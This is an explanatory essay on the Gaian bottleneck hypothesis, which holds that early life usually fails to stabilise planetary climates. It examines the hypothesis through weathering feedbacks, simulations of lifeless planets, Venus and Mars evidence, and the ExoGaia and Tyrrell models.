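# The Gaian bottleneck hypothesis: an early Great Filter in planetary climate regulation

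## What Chopra and Lineweaver propose

The Gaian bottleneck hypothesis is a possible explanation for why nobody has found life beyond Earth. The astrobiologists Chopra and Lineweaver proposed it in *The Case for a Gaian Bottleneck* (2016), which they wrote at the Australian National University. They argue that life may start on many wet rocky planets but nearly always dies out within about a billion years, because it does not evolve quickly enough to stabilize the climate. In their account, Earth is one of the rare planets where early microbes began to regulate greenhouse gases in time.

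### The Great Filter

The hypothesis is an answer to a question the physicist Enrico Fermi raised in 1950: if the universe has so many places where life could arise, where is everybody? Hanson (1998), an economist, turned the question into an argument about probabilities in *The Great Filter*. He gave humanity's descendants at least a one in a thousand chance of spreading outward at close to the speed of light within the next million years, visibly changing the star systems they settled. Astronomers see nothing that looks changed in this way, so there must be at least one very improbable step between lifeless matter and a civilisation that spreads visibly through space. Hanson called whatever makes the whole path so improbable the Great Filter.

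Hanson divides the path into nine stages: a suitable star system, a molecule that reproduces itself, simple cells, complex cells, sexual reproduction, multicellular life, tool-using animals with big brains, humanity's present state, and colonisation. The improbability can be concentrated in one stage or spread over several. In *The Great Filter*, Wilman, Nicholson and Haqq-Misra (2026) give an example with eleven hard steps, each with a 1 percent chance of success. Multiplying these gives a 10⁻²² chance of passing all eleven. The observable universe has about 10²² stars, so the expected number of colonising civilisations in it is about one.

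An early filter is an improbable step that life on Earth has already passed, and a late filter is one still ahead of humanity. The easier the past steps were, the more of the filter must lie in the future, so Hanson thought that evidence of extraterrestrials would probably be bad news. Chopra and Lineweaver place an improbable step very early, just after life begins.

### Habitable zones, feedbacks and Gaia

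Astronomers usually judge a planet's prospects for life by whether it orbits in the habitable zone, the range of distances from a star at which a rocky planet could keep liquid water on its surface. In 1979 Michael Hart calculated that a planet could stay habitable as the Sun brightened only between 0.95 and 1.01 times Earth's distance from the Sun. Modern estimates put the outer edge of the zone at 1.5 to 1.7 times Earth's distance. Most of the difference comes from the weathering of rock, a stabilising process that Hart left out.

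Weathering is a negative feedback, meaning that it counteracts changes in the climate, as a thermostat does. A positive feedback amplifies changes. For example, when a planet cools, more ice forms, the ice reflects sunlight, and the planet cools further. If positive feedbacks are strong and negative ones are weak, the planet can keep heating until it loses its water or keep cooling until it freezes.

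In 1974 James Lovelock and Lynn Margulis proposed that living things help to prevent this. Their Gaia hypothesis holds that life "acquired control of the planetary environment" (quoted in *Function, chance and purpose in the biosphere*, 2025) soon after it originated, and has kept conditions fit for itself ever since. The biologist Ford Doolittle reviewed Lovelock's first book on the subject in 1981. He saw nothing new in the idea that life had profoundly changed the Earth, but found it "novel, and daring" to suggest that life had done so in a way that secured its own survival (extract in *Overlapping attempts to falsify and Darwinize the Gaia hypothesis*, 2025). Biologists have objected ever since that planets do not breed and compete as organisms do, so it is hard to see how natural selection could have produced such an arrangement.

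### Is the origin of life the hard step?

The most common explanation of the silence is an emergence bottleneck, meaning that life very rarely starts. Chopra and Lineweaver test this by asking whether anything life needs is scarce.

Chopra and Lineweaver find no shortage of suitable stars, since the Sun does not differ from other stars in any way that could plausibly affect the origin of life. Rocky planets in habitable zones also seem common, although estimates vary by a factor of about a hundred. *Linking Methanogenesis in Low-Temperature Hydrothermal Vent Systems to Planetary Spectra* (2023) cites one study that puts such planets around 40 to 60 percent of Sun-like stars and another that gives around 0.5 percent. Even the low figure would mean about fifty million such planets in the Milky Way, if a tenth of its 10¹¹ stars are Sun-like. In *Other Earths, Gaian bottlenecks and Darwinized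 Gaias* (2025), Lineweaver and Chopra refer to tens of billions.

Stricter definitions give far fewer planets. *Exo-Geoscience Perspectives Beyond Habitability* (2026) reports an estimate of about 100,000 in the galaxy with a nitrogen and oxygen atmosphere like Earth's. But life produces Earth's oxygen, so that count is little help in estimating how many planets start out wet and rocky.

The materials for life are at least as common as the planets. Life on Earth consists mainly of hydrogen, oxygen, carbon, nitrogen, sulphur and phosphorus, which are among the most abundant elements in the universe. Meteorites also deliver amino acids. Rocky planets have sources of energy too, since their hot interiors drive chemical reactions near the surface and their stars supply light.

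That leaves the recipe, the sequence of reactions that turns the ingredients into something alive. Chemists have not reproduced it. Chopra and Lineweaver suggest that either the recipe is so convoluted that it rarely occurs in nature, or it is simple and chemists have not yet been resourceful enough to find it. They still consider an emergence bottleneck plausible, but think the evidence for it is weakening as research on the origin of life advances.

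That last step is a judgement, and the rest of the argument does little to support it. Life's ingredients could be common even if life started only once in a galaxy. Life's early appearance on Earth is also weak evidence, though Wilman and colleagues treat it as a hint that life starts easily. Hanson gives the example of someone who has one hour to open five locks in order, by trial and error, when the locks would normally take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours. The attempt nearly always fails. When it succeeds, the last three locks take 0.20, 0.24 and 0.24 hours on average, even though the last is a hundred times harder than the third. Similarly, observers exist only where every step needed to produce them succeeded, so they would tend to find that life began fairly early on their planet even if its origin was extremely improbable.

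So the paper does not rule out an emergence bottleneck. It gives a reason to look at what happens next.

### The drift away from habitability

The conditions needed to start life may differ from those needed to sustain it. Chopra and Lineweaver compare the two to an engine's spark plug and radiator, and *The evolution of habitability* (Lineweaver, Chopra and Mcintyre, 2018), a general review, makes the same distinction. A young planet might pass through conditions that suit the origin of life but have nothing to maintain them.

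Impacts dominate the early period. Large ones heat the surface, and they both deliver water and blast it away. Temperatures therefore swing widely, and planets from about 0.5 to 2 times Earth's distance from the Sun can be briefly habitable. As the impacts die down, the positive feedbacks dominate the climate. On a warming planet, water vapour rises high into the atmosphere, ultraviolet light splits it, and the hydrogen escapes to space. On a cooling planet, the water freezes. Chopra and Lineweaver interpret Venus and Mars as examples of these two outcomes. They doubt that weathering could have prevented either in the first billion years, because it works mainly on land above sea level and the young Earth probably had very little such land.

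Chopra and Lineweaver date the sequence from the planet's formation. For roughly the first 0.5 billion years, the surface is hot, heavily bombarded and lifeless. Between 0.5 and 1.0 billion years, it cools, and life emerges while the planet keeps losing water and other volatile substances. Between 1.0 and 1.5 billion years, the climate usually leaves the habitable range and life dies out. In rare cases, life evolves the ability to regulate the climate during this interval and persists for several billion more years, until the brightening star dries the planet out.

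Hanson distinguishes steps that life can keep attempting from "discrete" steps, which must succeed within a short period or never. The Gaian bottleneck is a discrete step because an ocean that has escaped to space does not return, so life cannot try again.

Chopra and Lineweaver call life's stabilising influence Gaian regulation, and their version does not require planets to compete. They borrow a model from the biologists Andrew Free and Nicholas Barton, in which global stability is a side effect of traits that organisms evolved for other reasons. Writers on Gaia usually date the start of regulation to about 2.5 billion years ago, but Chopra and Lineweaver suggest that it could have started more than a billion years earlier.

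### Where life could enter the feedbacks

The paper lists four climate feedbacks on a young rocky planet and marks a point in each where life could intervene.

| Feedback | Without life | Possible role of life |
|---|---|---|
| Greenhouse gases (positive) | Warmth puts more water vapour into the air, and the vapour traps more heat | Microbes produce and consume methane, carbon dioxide and hydrogen |
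| Ice albedo (positive) | Cold spreads ice, which reflects sunlight and deepens the cold | Organisms make the surface darker or lighter |
| Silicate weathering (negative, perhaps weak at first) | Warmth speeds up the reactions by which rock removes carbon dioxide from the air | Organisms speed up weathering |
| Low clouds (negative, uncertain) | Warmth evaporates more water, and the extra low cloud reflects sunlight | Organisms supply particles on which cloud droplets form |

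Chopra and Lineweaver cite earlier work for each of these roles and say little about how they would operate. Early life most likely affected greenhouse gases through methane, which some microbes produce and others consume, so the balance between them could shift the temperature. Donoghue, Lenton and colleagues (2025), in *Chance and purpose in the evolution of biospheres*, summarise work suggesting that methane was 100 to 10,000 times as abundant as oxygen in the air before oxygen built up. The same work suggests that life could also destabilise the climate, because methane may have fallen sharply enough to help bring ice to low latitudes when oxygen rose between 2.4 and 2.2 billion years ago.

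For ice albedo (the share of sunlight that ice reflects), one of the papers Chopra and Lineweaver cite is the 1983 paper in which Andrew Watson and Lovelock introduced Daisyworld, a model planet inhabited only by daisies. Dark daisies absorb sunlight and warm the planet. As *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* (2026) explains, they warm it past the temperature at which they grow best, until the heat limits their own reproduction. Although the daisies have no goal of stabilizing the temperature, it settles somewhere between their optimum and their upper limit, because further warming would reduce their numbers.

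Life's contribution is best documented for weathering. According to Wilman and colleagues, life speeds up the weathering reactions and stores carbon, and models predict that a lifeless Earth would be much hotter than today's. But a young planet with little dry land may not have had much weathering for life to speed up.

Clouds are the least certain of the four, because high clouds trap heat while low ones reflect sunlight, and the net effect is hard to calculate even for the modern Earth. One possible biological link is the 1987 CLAW hypothesis, named after its authors' initials, which proposes that organisms help form the particles around which cloud droplets condense. Life continues to make these clouds if they suit it, but declines and makes fewer if they do not. *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* treats this story as consistent, but says that this does not guarantee Earth's albedo came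 about that way.

All four entries show that life could affect the climate, but not that its effect would be stabilising, because a living thing that can steady a feedback can generally also upset it. Donoghue and colleagues raise this objection to the 2025 restatement of the hypothesis, where Lineweaver and Chopra reply that lineages that destabilised their planets would not have persisted.

### What the hypothesis predicts

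The paper contrasts three possible universes by the fossils that an explorer would find in them.

| Scenario | How often life starts | How long it usually lasts | Fossils |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergence bottleneck | Rarely | Billions of years | Very few planets have any |
| No bottleneck | Usually | Billions of years | Remains of complex life are abundant on old, dead planets |
| Gaian bottleneck | Possibly often | Less than a billion years | Widespread, and nearly all microbial |

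Venus and Mars are more accessible than planets around other stars, and any well-preserved rocks there from 3.8 to 4.3 billion years ago might hold the carbon isotope patterns that life leaves behind. Extinct Martian microbes would fit the hypothesis well, so Chopra and Lineweaver, unlike the philosopher Nick Bostrom, would not count them as bad news for humanity. Living microbes that originated separately from life on Earth would be evidence against both the Gaian bottleneck and the emergence bottleneck, though Chopra and Lineweaver admit that a separate origin would be difficult to prove.

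Astronomers could also test the hypothesis with telescopes. If planets lose their habitability unless life maintains it, nearly every old planet that is still habitable must have life. Liquid water on the surface of an old planet would then be a sign of life, and Chopra and Lineweaver suggest it may be a better one than oxygen. Most old rocky planets in habitable zones would be dead, with atmospheres in chemical equilibrium, where the gases have finished reacting. (Earth's air is far from equilibrium because organisms keep replenishing both oxygen and methane, which react together.) Atmospheres out of equilibrium would be rare except on planets younger than about two billion years, where life has started and not yet died out.

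The water test depends on the claim that lifeless planets lose their oceans, and *A whole-planet model of the Earth without life for terrestrial exoplanet studies* (2026) suggests that a planet may not need life to stay habitable. Still, the prediction makes the hypothesis falsifiable. Finding a few old planets with surface water and no trace of life would count against it, though not conclusively, because life deep underground could escape detection.

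Under an emergence bottleneck, life hardly ever starts. If planets can keep their climates habitable without it, the galaxy could contain many habitable planets with no life. Wilman and colleagues contrast this with the Gaian bottleneck, under which a search should find inhabited planets or inhospitable ones, but none that stay habitable for long without life.

The hypothesis is closer to Rare Earth, the argument that Peter Ward and Donald Brownlee published in 2000. They held that microbial life may be widespread but complex life is rare, because it needs an unlikely combination of physical circumstances, such as a large moon and a giant planet in the right place. Stern and Gerya (2024) similarly argue in *The importance of continents, oceans and plate tectonics* that advanced civilisations require both continents and oceans, and that the shift to modern plate tectonics greatly sped up the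 evolution of complex species. Wilman and colleagues class the Gaian bottleneck as a development within the Rare Earth framework. Unlike Ward and Brownlee's argument, it holds that microbial life is itself short-lived on most planets, and that a planet's fate depends more on how fast its microbes happen to evolve than on its physical features. If it is right, we should expect a search to find very few old planets with thriving microbes, rather than the many that Rare Earth implies.

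### How rare is success?

The 2016 paper is a conceptual argument, with no calculation of how often life gets through the bottleneck. Its case for rarity rests largely on an analogy. Chopra and Lineweaver point out that linguists can explain how English developed, but nobody concludes that English must have developed on other planets. Climate regulation might be a similar quirk of Earth's history, or most biospheres might develop it, and the analogy doesn't show which. Chopra and Lineweaver mention one published estimate, of about 500,000 "sister Gaias" in the Milky Way, as a possible objection, but note that further physical requirements could reduce the figure.

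The bottleneck could explain the silence on its own only if biospheres very rarely got through it. Suppose that life starts on ten billion planets in the Milky Way and that every later step towards a visible civilisation is easy. For Earth to be the only success, the chance of getting through the bottleneck would have to be about one in ten billion. If the chance were one in a million, ten thousand biospheres would survive, and some other improbable step would be needed to explain why we see no other civilisations.

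## Checking the first premise: lifeless planets lose their habitable climate

The Gaian bottleneck hypothesis requires that only life can keep a young planet's temperature habitable. If rock, water and volcanoes can do it, microbes could survive without regulating the climate. Chopra and Lineweaver accept that a lifeless planet could stay habitable if its rock weathered fast enough, so their premise is that weathering and other non-living feedbacks are too weak during roughly a planet's first billion years.

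### How a planet leaves the habitable range

Air normally gets colder with height, so water vapour condenses and falls back before it reaches the upper atmosphere. On a hot enough planet, the vapour does reach the upper atmosphere, and the planet loses its water as hydrogen escapes to space. Astronomers call this state a moist greenhouse. Abbot, Cowan and Ciesla (2012), in *Indication of insensitivity of planetary weathering behavior and habitable zone*, put its start at an average surface temperature of about 67 °C. In a runaway greenhouse, the oceans evaporate completely.

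Both states were probably harder to reach when the Sun was young and nearly 30 percent dimmer. Coy, Kite and Graham (2025), in *The Role of Tectonic Luck in Long-Term Habitability of Abiotic Earth-like Planets*, consider a full runaway unlikely on Earth at today's sunlight or less. They add that some models with enough carbon dioxide produce a moist greenhouse at only 27 to 29 °C, but other researchers dispute this.

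Runaway glaciation starts because ice reflects about 60 percent of sunlight, while land reflects 30 percent and open ocean 10 percent. Published model estimates of the average temperature at which the freeze becomes unstoppable range from 7 °C down to −8 °C.

However, a frozen planet can thaw. Weathering slows under the ice while volcanoes keep releasing carbon dioxide, which builds up until it warms the planet enough to melt the ice. Earth has probably recovered from at least two clusters of global freezes. The recovery fails if the poles become cold enough for carbon dioxide to freeze, which Coy and colleagues expect only on planets that get less than about 62 percent of Earth's present sunlight. A planet at Mars's distance would have got about 30 percent when the planets were newly formed, but Earth got about 70 percent, so a global freeze at Earth's distance need not be permanent.

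### The weathering thermostat

Carbon dioxide dissolves in rain and makes it slightly acidic. The acid dissolves silicate rock, and rivers carry the calcium and bicarbonate to the sea, where they form calcium carbonate, the main mineral in limestone. For a simple silicate, the net reaction is:

CaSiO₃ + CO₂ → CaCO₃ + SiO₂

Moving plates carry some of the carbonate down into the mantle. Heat there turns it back into silicate and releases carbon dioxide, which volcanoes return to the air. Organisms make most of the carbonate on Earth today, but Abbot and colleagues point out that the cycle does not need them. Without life, dissolved minerals would build up in the sea until carbonate formed.

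The cycle stabilises the climate because warmth speeds up the reactions and usually brings more rain. In 1981 Walker, Hays and Kasting wrote the weathering rate W as:

W = k · q · e^((T − T₀)/17.7) · (p/p₀)^0.3

Here q is the runoff from land, T is the average temperature in degrees Celsius, p is the amount of carbon dioxide in the air, T₀ and p₀ are reference values, and k is a constant. Warming by 10 °C raises weathering by about 76 percent, even if runoff and carbon dioxide stay the same.

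A planet without such a feedback could quickly become uninhabitable. *Chance played a role in determining whether Earth stayed habitable* (Tyrrell, 2020) describes calculations from the 1990s of what would happen if the flows of carbon into and out of Earth's air and oceans differed by 25 percent. The oceans would freeze within a few million years if more carbon left than entered, and would boil away within a few tens of millions of years if more entered than left. Earth has stayed habitable for much longer than that, three or four billion years.

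With the feedback, the planet would stay habitable despite the same imbalance. In the 1981 formula, weathering increases by about 15 percent per degree, so a 25 percent rise in volcanic carbon dioxide would warm the planet by about 1.6 °C before weathering balanced the extra supply. Coy and colleagues cite a newer estimate for the present Earth of only 3.2 percent per degree. At that strength, the planet would warm by about 7 °C, a large change that would still leave it habitable.

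The thermostat also determines how many planets are candidates for life. Including it makes the habitable zone roughly ten times as wide as the one Hart calculated in 1979.

Evidence that weathering has controlled Earth's temperature is mixed. *Water versus land on temperate rocky planets* (2025) treats some negative feedback as far more likely than a lucky balance between carbon sources and sinks. But Tyrrell notes that weathering does not seem to have slowed as the climate cooled over the last 66 million years. Some researchers also attribute the recovery from a sharp warming about 55 million years ago to the burial of organic carbon, which requires life.

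Rocky planets may not all have the same feedback, either. *Climates of Terrestrial Exoplanets and Biosignatures* (2026) describes conditions in which chemical equilibrium limits how much rock can dissolve. Weathering then slows as the temperature rises, which amplifies the warming.

### How much land does the thermostat need?

Chopra and Lineweaver accept that the thermostat works today, but they think its strength is roughly proportional to the area of land above water. They cite an estimate that land covered only 2 to 3 percent of Earth's surface 2.5 billion years ago, compared with about 30 percent now. They acknowledge that if there was plenty of land before 3.8 billion years ago, weathering could have stabilised the climate without life.

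Earth's early land area is still uncertain. Krissansen-Totton, Arney and Catling (2018), in *Constraining the climate and ocean pH of the early Earth*, allow for 10 to 75 percent of today's land area, or about 3 to 22 percent of the planet's surface, between 4.0 and 2.5 billion years ago. Abramov, Medvegy and colleagues (2026), in *A Hadean timeline for the emergence of the RNA World*, refer to evidence of dry land before 4 billion years ago, but this doesn't establish how much there was.

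Land area may matter less than Chopra and Lineweaver assume. In a simple model of climate and weathering, Abbot and colleagues reduced land from 99 percent of the planet's surface to 1 percent, about the combined size of Greenland and Mexico. The planet became moderately warmer, but its temperature responded to a brightening star in nearly the same way. With less land, carbon dioxide builds up until each square kilometre weathers fast enough to make up for the lost area. Land area therefore mainly affects the temperature the thermostat settles at, and has little effect on how well it resists change. Chopra and Lineweaver cite this paper when they describe early land as scarce, but do not address its main result.

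Still, the result is least secure for young planets. The near-independence from land area holds best when land covers more than about 10 percent of the surface or the planet gets at least as much sunlight as Earth does now, and the early Earth may have met neither condition. The result also requires the remaining land to keep supplying fresh rock. A planet with no land has no thermostat in this model, because Abbot and colleagues assume that weathering on the sea floor does not respond to surface temperature.

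### Weathering on the sea floor

Seawater circulates through the volcanic rock of the ocean floor, dissolves some of it and deposits carbonate in the pores. This removes carbon dioxide and requires no land. The process can stabilize the climate only if it speeds up when the surface warms, which depends on what sets the temperature inside the rock. Abbot and colleagues assume that heat from Earth's interior sets it. Krissansen-Totton and colleagues let the rock's temperature also vary with the climate, because data and climate models show that deep-ocean temperature follows surface temperature. In laboratory experiments, the rate at which this rock dissolves depends moderately on temperature.

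They ran their model of the last four billion years 10,000 times, drawing uncertain quantities such as land area and volcanic activity from wide ranges. The model gave average temperatures of about −2 to 41 °C between 4.0 and 2.5 billion years ago. When they removed all the early land, the planet warmed by 10 to 15 °C before the sea floor took up enough carbon dioxide to balance volcanic emissions. The median was then about 32 °C, and the top of the range for four billion years ago was only about 55 °C.

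These runs cover 3.5 to 3.0 billion years ago, when Earth was at the age at which Chopra and Lineweaver expect most planets to lose their habitable climates. Krissansen-Totton and colleagues also conclude that the early Earth needed little or no methane to stay habitable, so microbes need not have supplied any.

The result depends heavily on how sea-floor weathering responds to temperature. When the team held sea-floor weathering constant, the temperature range for four billion years ago extended to about 97 °C. If fresh rock ran short both on land and on the sea floor, carbon dioxide would reach excessive levels within a few hundred million years. *Water versus land on temperate rocky planets* cites arguments that weathering is less effective on the sea floor than on land, and suggests that the thermostat may need both exposed land and water.

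### Simulated planets without life

Coy and colleagues tested the premise more directly by simulating lifeless Earth-sized planets. In their model, continents are discs that drift around a sphere. Where discs collide, mountains rise and expose fresh rock, and elsewhere the soil gradually loses the minerals that react with carbon dioxide. The team varied the number of continents and set the total land area between 3 and 60 percent of the surface. They counted a planet as a failure if its average temperature rose above 40 °C or fell to 0 °C.

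| Source of fresh rock on land | Star | Sea-floor weathering | Planets that stayed in range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continental collisions only | Constant | Constant | 16% |
| Collisions, plus a minimum supply from processes such as dust and erosion | Constant | Constant | 95% |
| Same as above | Brightening | Constant | 32% |
| Same as above | Brightening | Responds to temperature | 97% |

Many of the failed planets could still have microbes. The 40 °C limit is roughly where most complex life can no longer complete its life cycle, but some microbes grow above 100 °C. A frozen planet might also thaw, as Earth did.

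However, the simulations start with a balanced carbon cycle at 13 °C, and the runs with a brightening star begin three billion years ago. They leave out the chaotic early period that matters most to the hypothesis. Random changes in volcanic output also caused many more failures, especially on planets with little land. Young planets probably have little land and a lot of volcanism.

But even the lowest survival rate is a problem for the Gaian bottleneck as a complete explanation of why we see no signs of alien civilizations. If 16 percent of lifeless planets stay in the habitable range, at least 16 percent of inhabited ones should too, unless life makes their climates worse. Out of ten billion planets where life starts, 1.6 billion would stay habitable without life regulating the climate. The early period would have to be far more destructive than anything in these simulations to reduce that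 to about one planet.

### Did bombardment last long enough?

The other threat to early life in Chopra and Lineweaver's account is impacts, which keep a planet lifeless for about its first 0.5 billion years.

Abramov and colleagues modelled how impacts heated Earth's crust between 4.5 and 3.5 billion years ago. In their simulation, about 40 impacts between 4.5 and 4.29 billion years ago were large enough to vaporise the oceans. Six or seven struck in each of the first ten-million-year intervals, but after 4.43 billion years ago there was at most one per interval. By 4.25 billion years ago, more than half of the top 300 metres of crust had cooled below 110 °C and stayed below that temperature. When they assumed a smaller total mass of impactors, conditions became mild about 70 million years earlier.

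The model leaves out hot debris and the heating of the oceans, so it may understate how bad conditions were at the surface. Even so, the worst of the bombardment ends a few hundred million years earlier in the model than in Chopra and Lineweaver's account. A planet could still lose its water afterwards, but if the bombardment ended that early, impacts are a poor explanation for extinctions a billion years after the planet formed.

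The earlier date also allows a rough test of whether lifeless planets drift away from habitability. Ancient zircon crystals suggest that Earth had a stable crust and liquid water soon after 4.4 billion years ago. Abramov and colleagues place the RNA world, a proposed stage of life before DNA, at about 4.33 billion years ago. If both dates are right, Earth kept its liquid water for about 70 million years without life to regulate the climate. By comparison, a 25 percent carbon imbalance would freeze today's oceans within a few million years.

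That is weak evidence that something non-living was already stabilising the climate. The early air and oceans probably held more carbon, so they would have changed more slowly anyway. Observers could also arise only on a planet that got through this period, even if most planets did not.

### Venus and Mars

Chopra and Lineweaver use hydrogen isotopes as evidence that Venus and Mars lost most of their water. Ordinary hydrogen escapes to space more easily than deuterium, its heavier form, so a planet that loses water is left with a higher proportion of deuterium. They give the relative proportions of deuterium for Venus, Mars, Earth and the Sun as 2000:70:10:1. They infer that Venus lost nearly all its water and that Mars lost about 85 percent, with the rest now frozen.

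This can't show whether the water was ever liquid, since a planet can lose hydrogen from steam without having had an ocean. *A dry Venusian interior constrained by atmospheric chemistry* (Constantinou, Shorttle and Rimmer, 2024) points out that a continuing supply of water from comets or volcanoes could also explain Venus's ratio.

Chemical reactions destroy water vapour, carbon dioxide and carbonyl sulphide in Venus's atmosphere, so volcanoes must replace these gases if the atmosphere is stable. Constantinou and colleagues calculated that water makes up at most 6 percent of the replacement gas, which implies that the planet's interior is dry. A planet that cooled quickly enough to form oceans should have kept much more water in its mantle. They conclude that Venus lost its water as steam while its surface was still molten, and never had oceans.

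In the rival account, Venus had shallow oceans and a mild climate for billions of years, until enormous eruptions filled the air with greenhouse gases. Climate models can produce either history, depending on whether Venus starts cool or hot. On a cool Venus, clouds form on the day side and reflect sunlight. On a hot Venus, clouds form on the night side and trap heat, so the steam never condenses into an ocean.

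Neither history fits the Gaian bottleneck well. If Venus never had oceans, surface life probably never started there, so Venus is not an example of early extinction. If it had oceans for billions of years, it stayed habitable long after Chopra and Lineweaver expect most planets to become uninhabitable. An ocean that formed and disappeared within about 1.5 billion years would support their hypothesis, but neither of the main accounts includes one.

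Mars is better evidence that a planet can lose its habitability, because water clearly shaped its surface. But Mars has only a tenth of Earth's mass, and Spohn, Roberge and colleagues (2026), in *Exo-Geoscience Perspectives Beyond Habitability*, write that it could not sustain a habitable atmosphere for long. It also gets less than half of Earth's sunlight, well below the level at which a frozen planet should thaw itself. Its size and distance from the Sun could explain what happened there, so Mars is a poor guide to Earth-sized planets closer to their stars.

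### Looking for an old, temperate, lifeless planet

Finding an old planet that still has surface water but no life would be the strongest evidence against the premise. Astronomers could look for one among the 6,065 planets they had confirmed around other stars by December 2025. Spohn and colleagues count 1,446 whose estimated size, mass and density suggest they are rocky, but only some of these are in habitable zones.

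Astronomers are not yet close to settling this question with telescopes. They would have to show that a planet is more than about two billion years old, has liquid water on its surface and has no life. Spohn and colleagues say that properties such as the balance between land and ocean are difficult to observe with current methods. Ruling out life, including life deep underground, is even harder.

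With better instruments, a small sample could be informative. Suppose astronomers identified 30 old, lifeless, Earth-like planets, chosen without regard to their present climate. If 16 percent of lifeless planets stay temperate, about five of the 30 should still have surface water. Finding none would only show, with 95 percent confidence, that the true share is below about 10 percent. Finding just one would show, with the same confidence, that the share is above about 0.17 percent, or about 17 million of every ten billion such planets.

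## Checking the second premise: life rarely stabilises a climate in time

The Gaian bottleneck hypothesis requires not only that lifeless planets usually lose their habitable climates, but also that life can stabilise a climate and seldom does so in time. The two claims about life are hard to defend together. If living things tend to regulate their planets, most biospheres should survive, but if they don't, there is less reason to think that life, rather than geology or luck, kept Earth habitable.

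Chopra and Lineweaver compare climate regulation to the English language, which has a full explanation but is still a fluke, so both parts could be true. Eyes also have an evolutionary explanation, but they evolved independently in many groups of animals. Earth's is the only biosphere anyone has observed, so researchers use models to investigate whether regulation is more like English or eyes.

### ExoGaia: microbes on simulated planets

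In *Gaian bottlenecks and planetary habitability maintained by evolving model biospheres*, Nicholson, Wilkinson and colleagues (2018) built a computer model called ExoGaia to see whether bottlenecks would occur on simple planets with evolving microbes.

Each planet can have up to eight gases, which either trap heat or reflect starlight. Some gases flow into the atmosphere at a steady rate, and a fixed fraction of the air escapes at each time step. Geological reactions turn some gases into others. A planet's connectivity is the probability that such a reaction links any given pair of gases. The temperature settles at:

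T = S · (1 − R) / (1 − I)

Here S is the energy from the star, R is the fraction of starlight the air reflects, and I is the fraction of heat it retains. The team set S to 500 and the microbes' preferred temperature to 1,000, both in arbitrary units, so a planet with no reflective gases must retain half its heat to suit them.

The atmosphere starts empty, and most planets warm up as it thickens. When a planet reaches the preferred temperature, the team adds one species of microbe. Each species eats one gas and excretes another, and mutations produce new species. Without life, more than 70 percent of the planets would end up too hot.

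The microbes can regulate the temperature because they cool the planet by eating an atmosphere that mostly traps heat. If the planet is slightly colder than they prefer, any warming helps them multiply, so they eat more gas and the planet cools again. If the planet is hotter than they prefer, warming reduces their numbers, gas builds up, and the planet gets hotter still. The temperature can therefore stabilise below the microbes' optimum but not above it.

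The team simulated 100 planets at each of nine levels of connectivity and ran each planet 100 times with different random mutations. They found five classes of planet.

| Class | What happens to life | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme | Always dies out quickly | The planet never reaches a habitable temperature |
| Doomed | Always dies out quickly | Microbes cool the planet, and it warms up again too slowly |
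| Critical | Often takes hold, but may die out at any time | Few geological reactions turn the microbes' waste back into food |
| Bottleneck | Either dies out early or lasts to the end | Two gases build up unless microbes evolve to eat both |
| Abiding | Always lasts to the end | Geological reactions recycle nearly all the waste |

The bottleneck planets behave much as Chopra and Lineweaver propose. On one of them, no geological reaction removed two of the heat-trapping gases, and the first microbes ate only one of the two. In one run, their descendants evolved to eat the other, and life lasted to the end. In another run they did not, and the planet overheated. Both runs used the same planet, so the outcome depended on which mutations happened to occur early enough.

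However, bottleneck planets are only one class of five, and many planets in the model have no bottleneck at all.

| Connectivity | Planets where life always failed to take hold | Planets with mixed results | Planets where life always lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 18 | 81 | 1 |
| 0.3 | 38 | 55 | 7 |
| 0.5 | 39 | 30 | 31 |
| 0.7 | 15 | 21 | 64 |
| 0.9 | 12 | 11 | 77 |

Across all nine levels, life always lasted on 305 of the 900 planets and always failed on 237. The other 358 were either critical or bottleneck planets. On highly connected planets, life usually regulated the climate, contrary to the second premise. But these numbers are weak evidence about real planets, because Nicholson and colleagues deliberately chose gases that trap heat on average, so that many planets would become warm enough for life. They consider it important that the five classes exist, not how common each one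 is.

The model also leaves out the weathering thermostat. Nicholson and colleagues kept all geological reactions independent of temperature so that any regulation had to come from the microbes. This makes the model a good test of whether life can regulate a climate, but we can learn little from it about whether a planet needs life to do so.

The omission may also make life look more dangerous than it is. On 44 of the model planets, the temperature would have been habitable without life. Only one of these was abiding, and most were critical or doomed, because the microbes cooled them from an already suitable temperature. A real planet with a working thermostat might recover. Still, the result is a reason for caution about Coy and colleagues' simulations of lifeless planets, because a planet that would stay habitable without life may not do so once life appears.

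### Tyrrell's simulation and observer selection

Tyrrell asked how much of a planet's success comes from its feedbacks and how much from luck. In his simulation, the temperature T of each planet changes over time t according to:

dT/dt = f(T) + φt

The function f(T) gives the rate of warming or cooling from all the planet's feedbacks combined, and φ represents slow changes such as a brightening star. Tyrrell chose both at random, without favouring stable planets. Random shocks, representing events such as asteroid impacts and huge eruptions, also changed the temperature. Over three billion years, an average planet would have about 12,000 shocks of around 2 °C, 220 of around 8 °C, and two or three of around 32 °C. A run succeeded if the planet stayed between −10 and 60 °C throughout.

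He first tried two extreme cases. A planet with no feedbacks failed in all 1,000 runs, and one with ideal feedbacks succeeded in all 1,000. He then generated 100,000 planets and ran each one 100 times, with different shocks and starting temperatures. About 1.45 percent of the runs succeeded. Of the 100,000 planets, 8,710 succeeded at least once, but only one succeeded every time.

A planet that succeeded on its first run had a 39 percent chance of succeeding on a second. The chance would have been 1.45 percent, the same as for any other planet, if luck alone had decided the outcome, and 100 percent if feedbacks alone had.

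The 39 percent figure also illustrates observer selection, the fact that observers can only exist on planets where they could arise. The 8,710 planets that succeeded at least once did so in about 17 percent of their runs on average. But planets with better feedbacks account for more of the successes, so if we choose a successful run at random, its planet has an average success rate of 39 percent. Observers are similarly selected, so they should expect their planet to have better feedbacks than most. They should also expect it to have been lucky, since it would fail 61 percent of the time on average if its history were repeated.

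Earth's long habitability is therefore some evidence that Earth has stabilising feedbacks, but very weak evidence that life usually stabilises a climate. We would see the same unbroken record of habitability whether life stabilised the climate on one inhabited planet in ten or one in a billion, as long as there were enough planets for at least one success.

Tyrrell attributes Earth's habitability to feedbacks and luck, and he rejects the Gaia hypothesis because he thinks it lacks a clear mechanism and conflicts with recent evidence. But his simulation doesn't test that view, because the function f(T) combines living and non-living processes, and a planet that stayed habitable could owe its stability to either.

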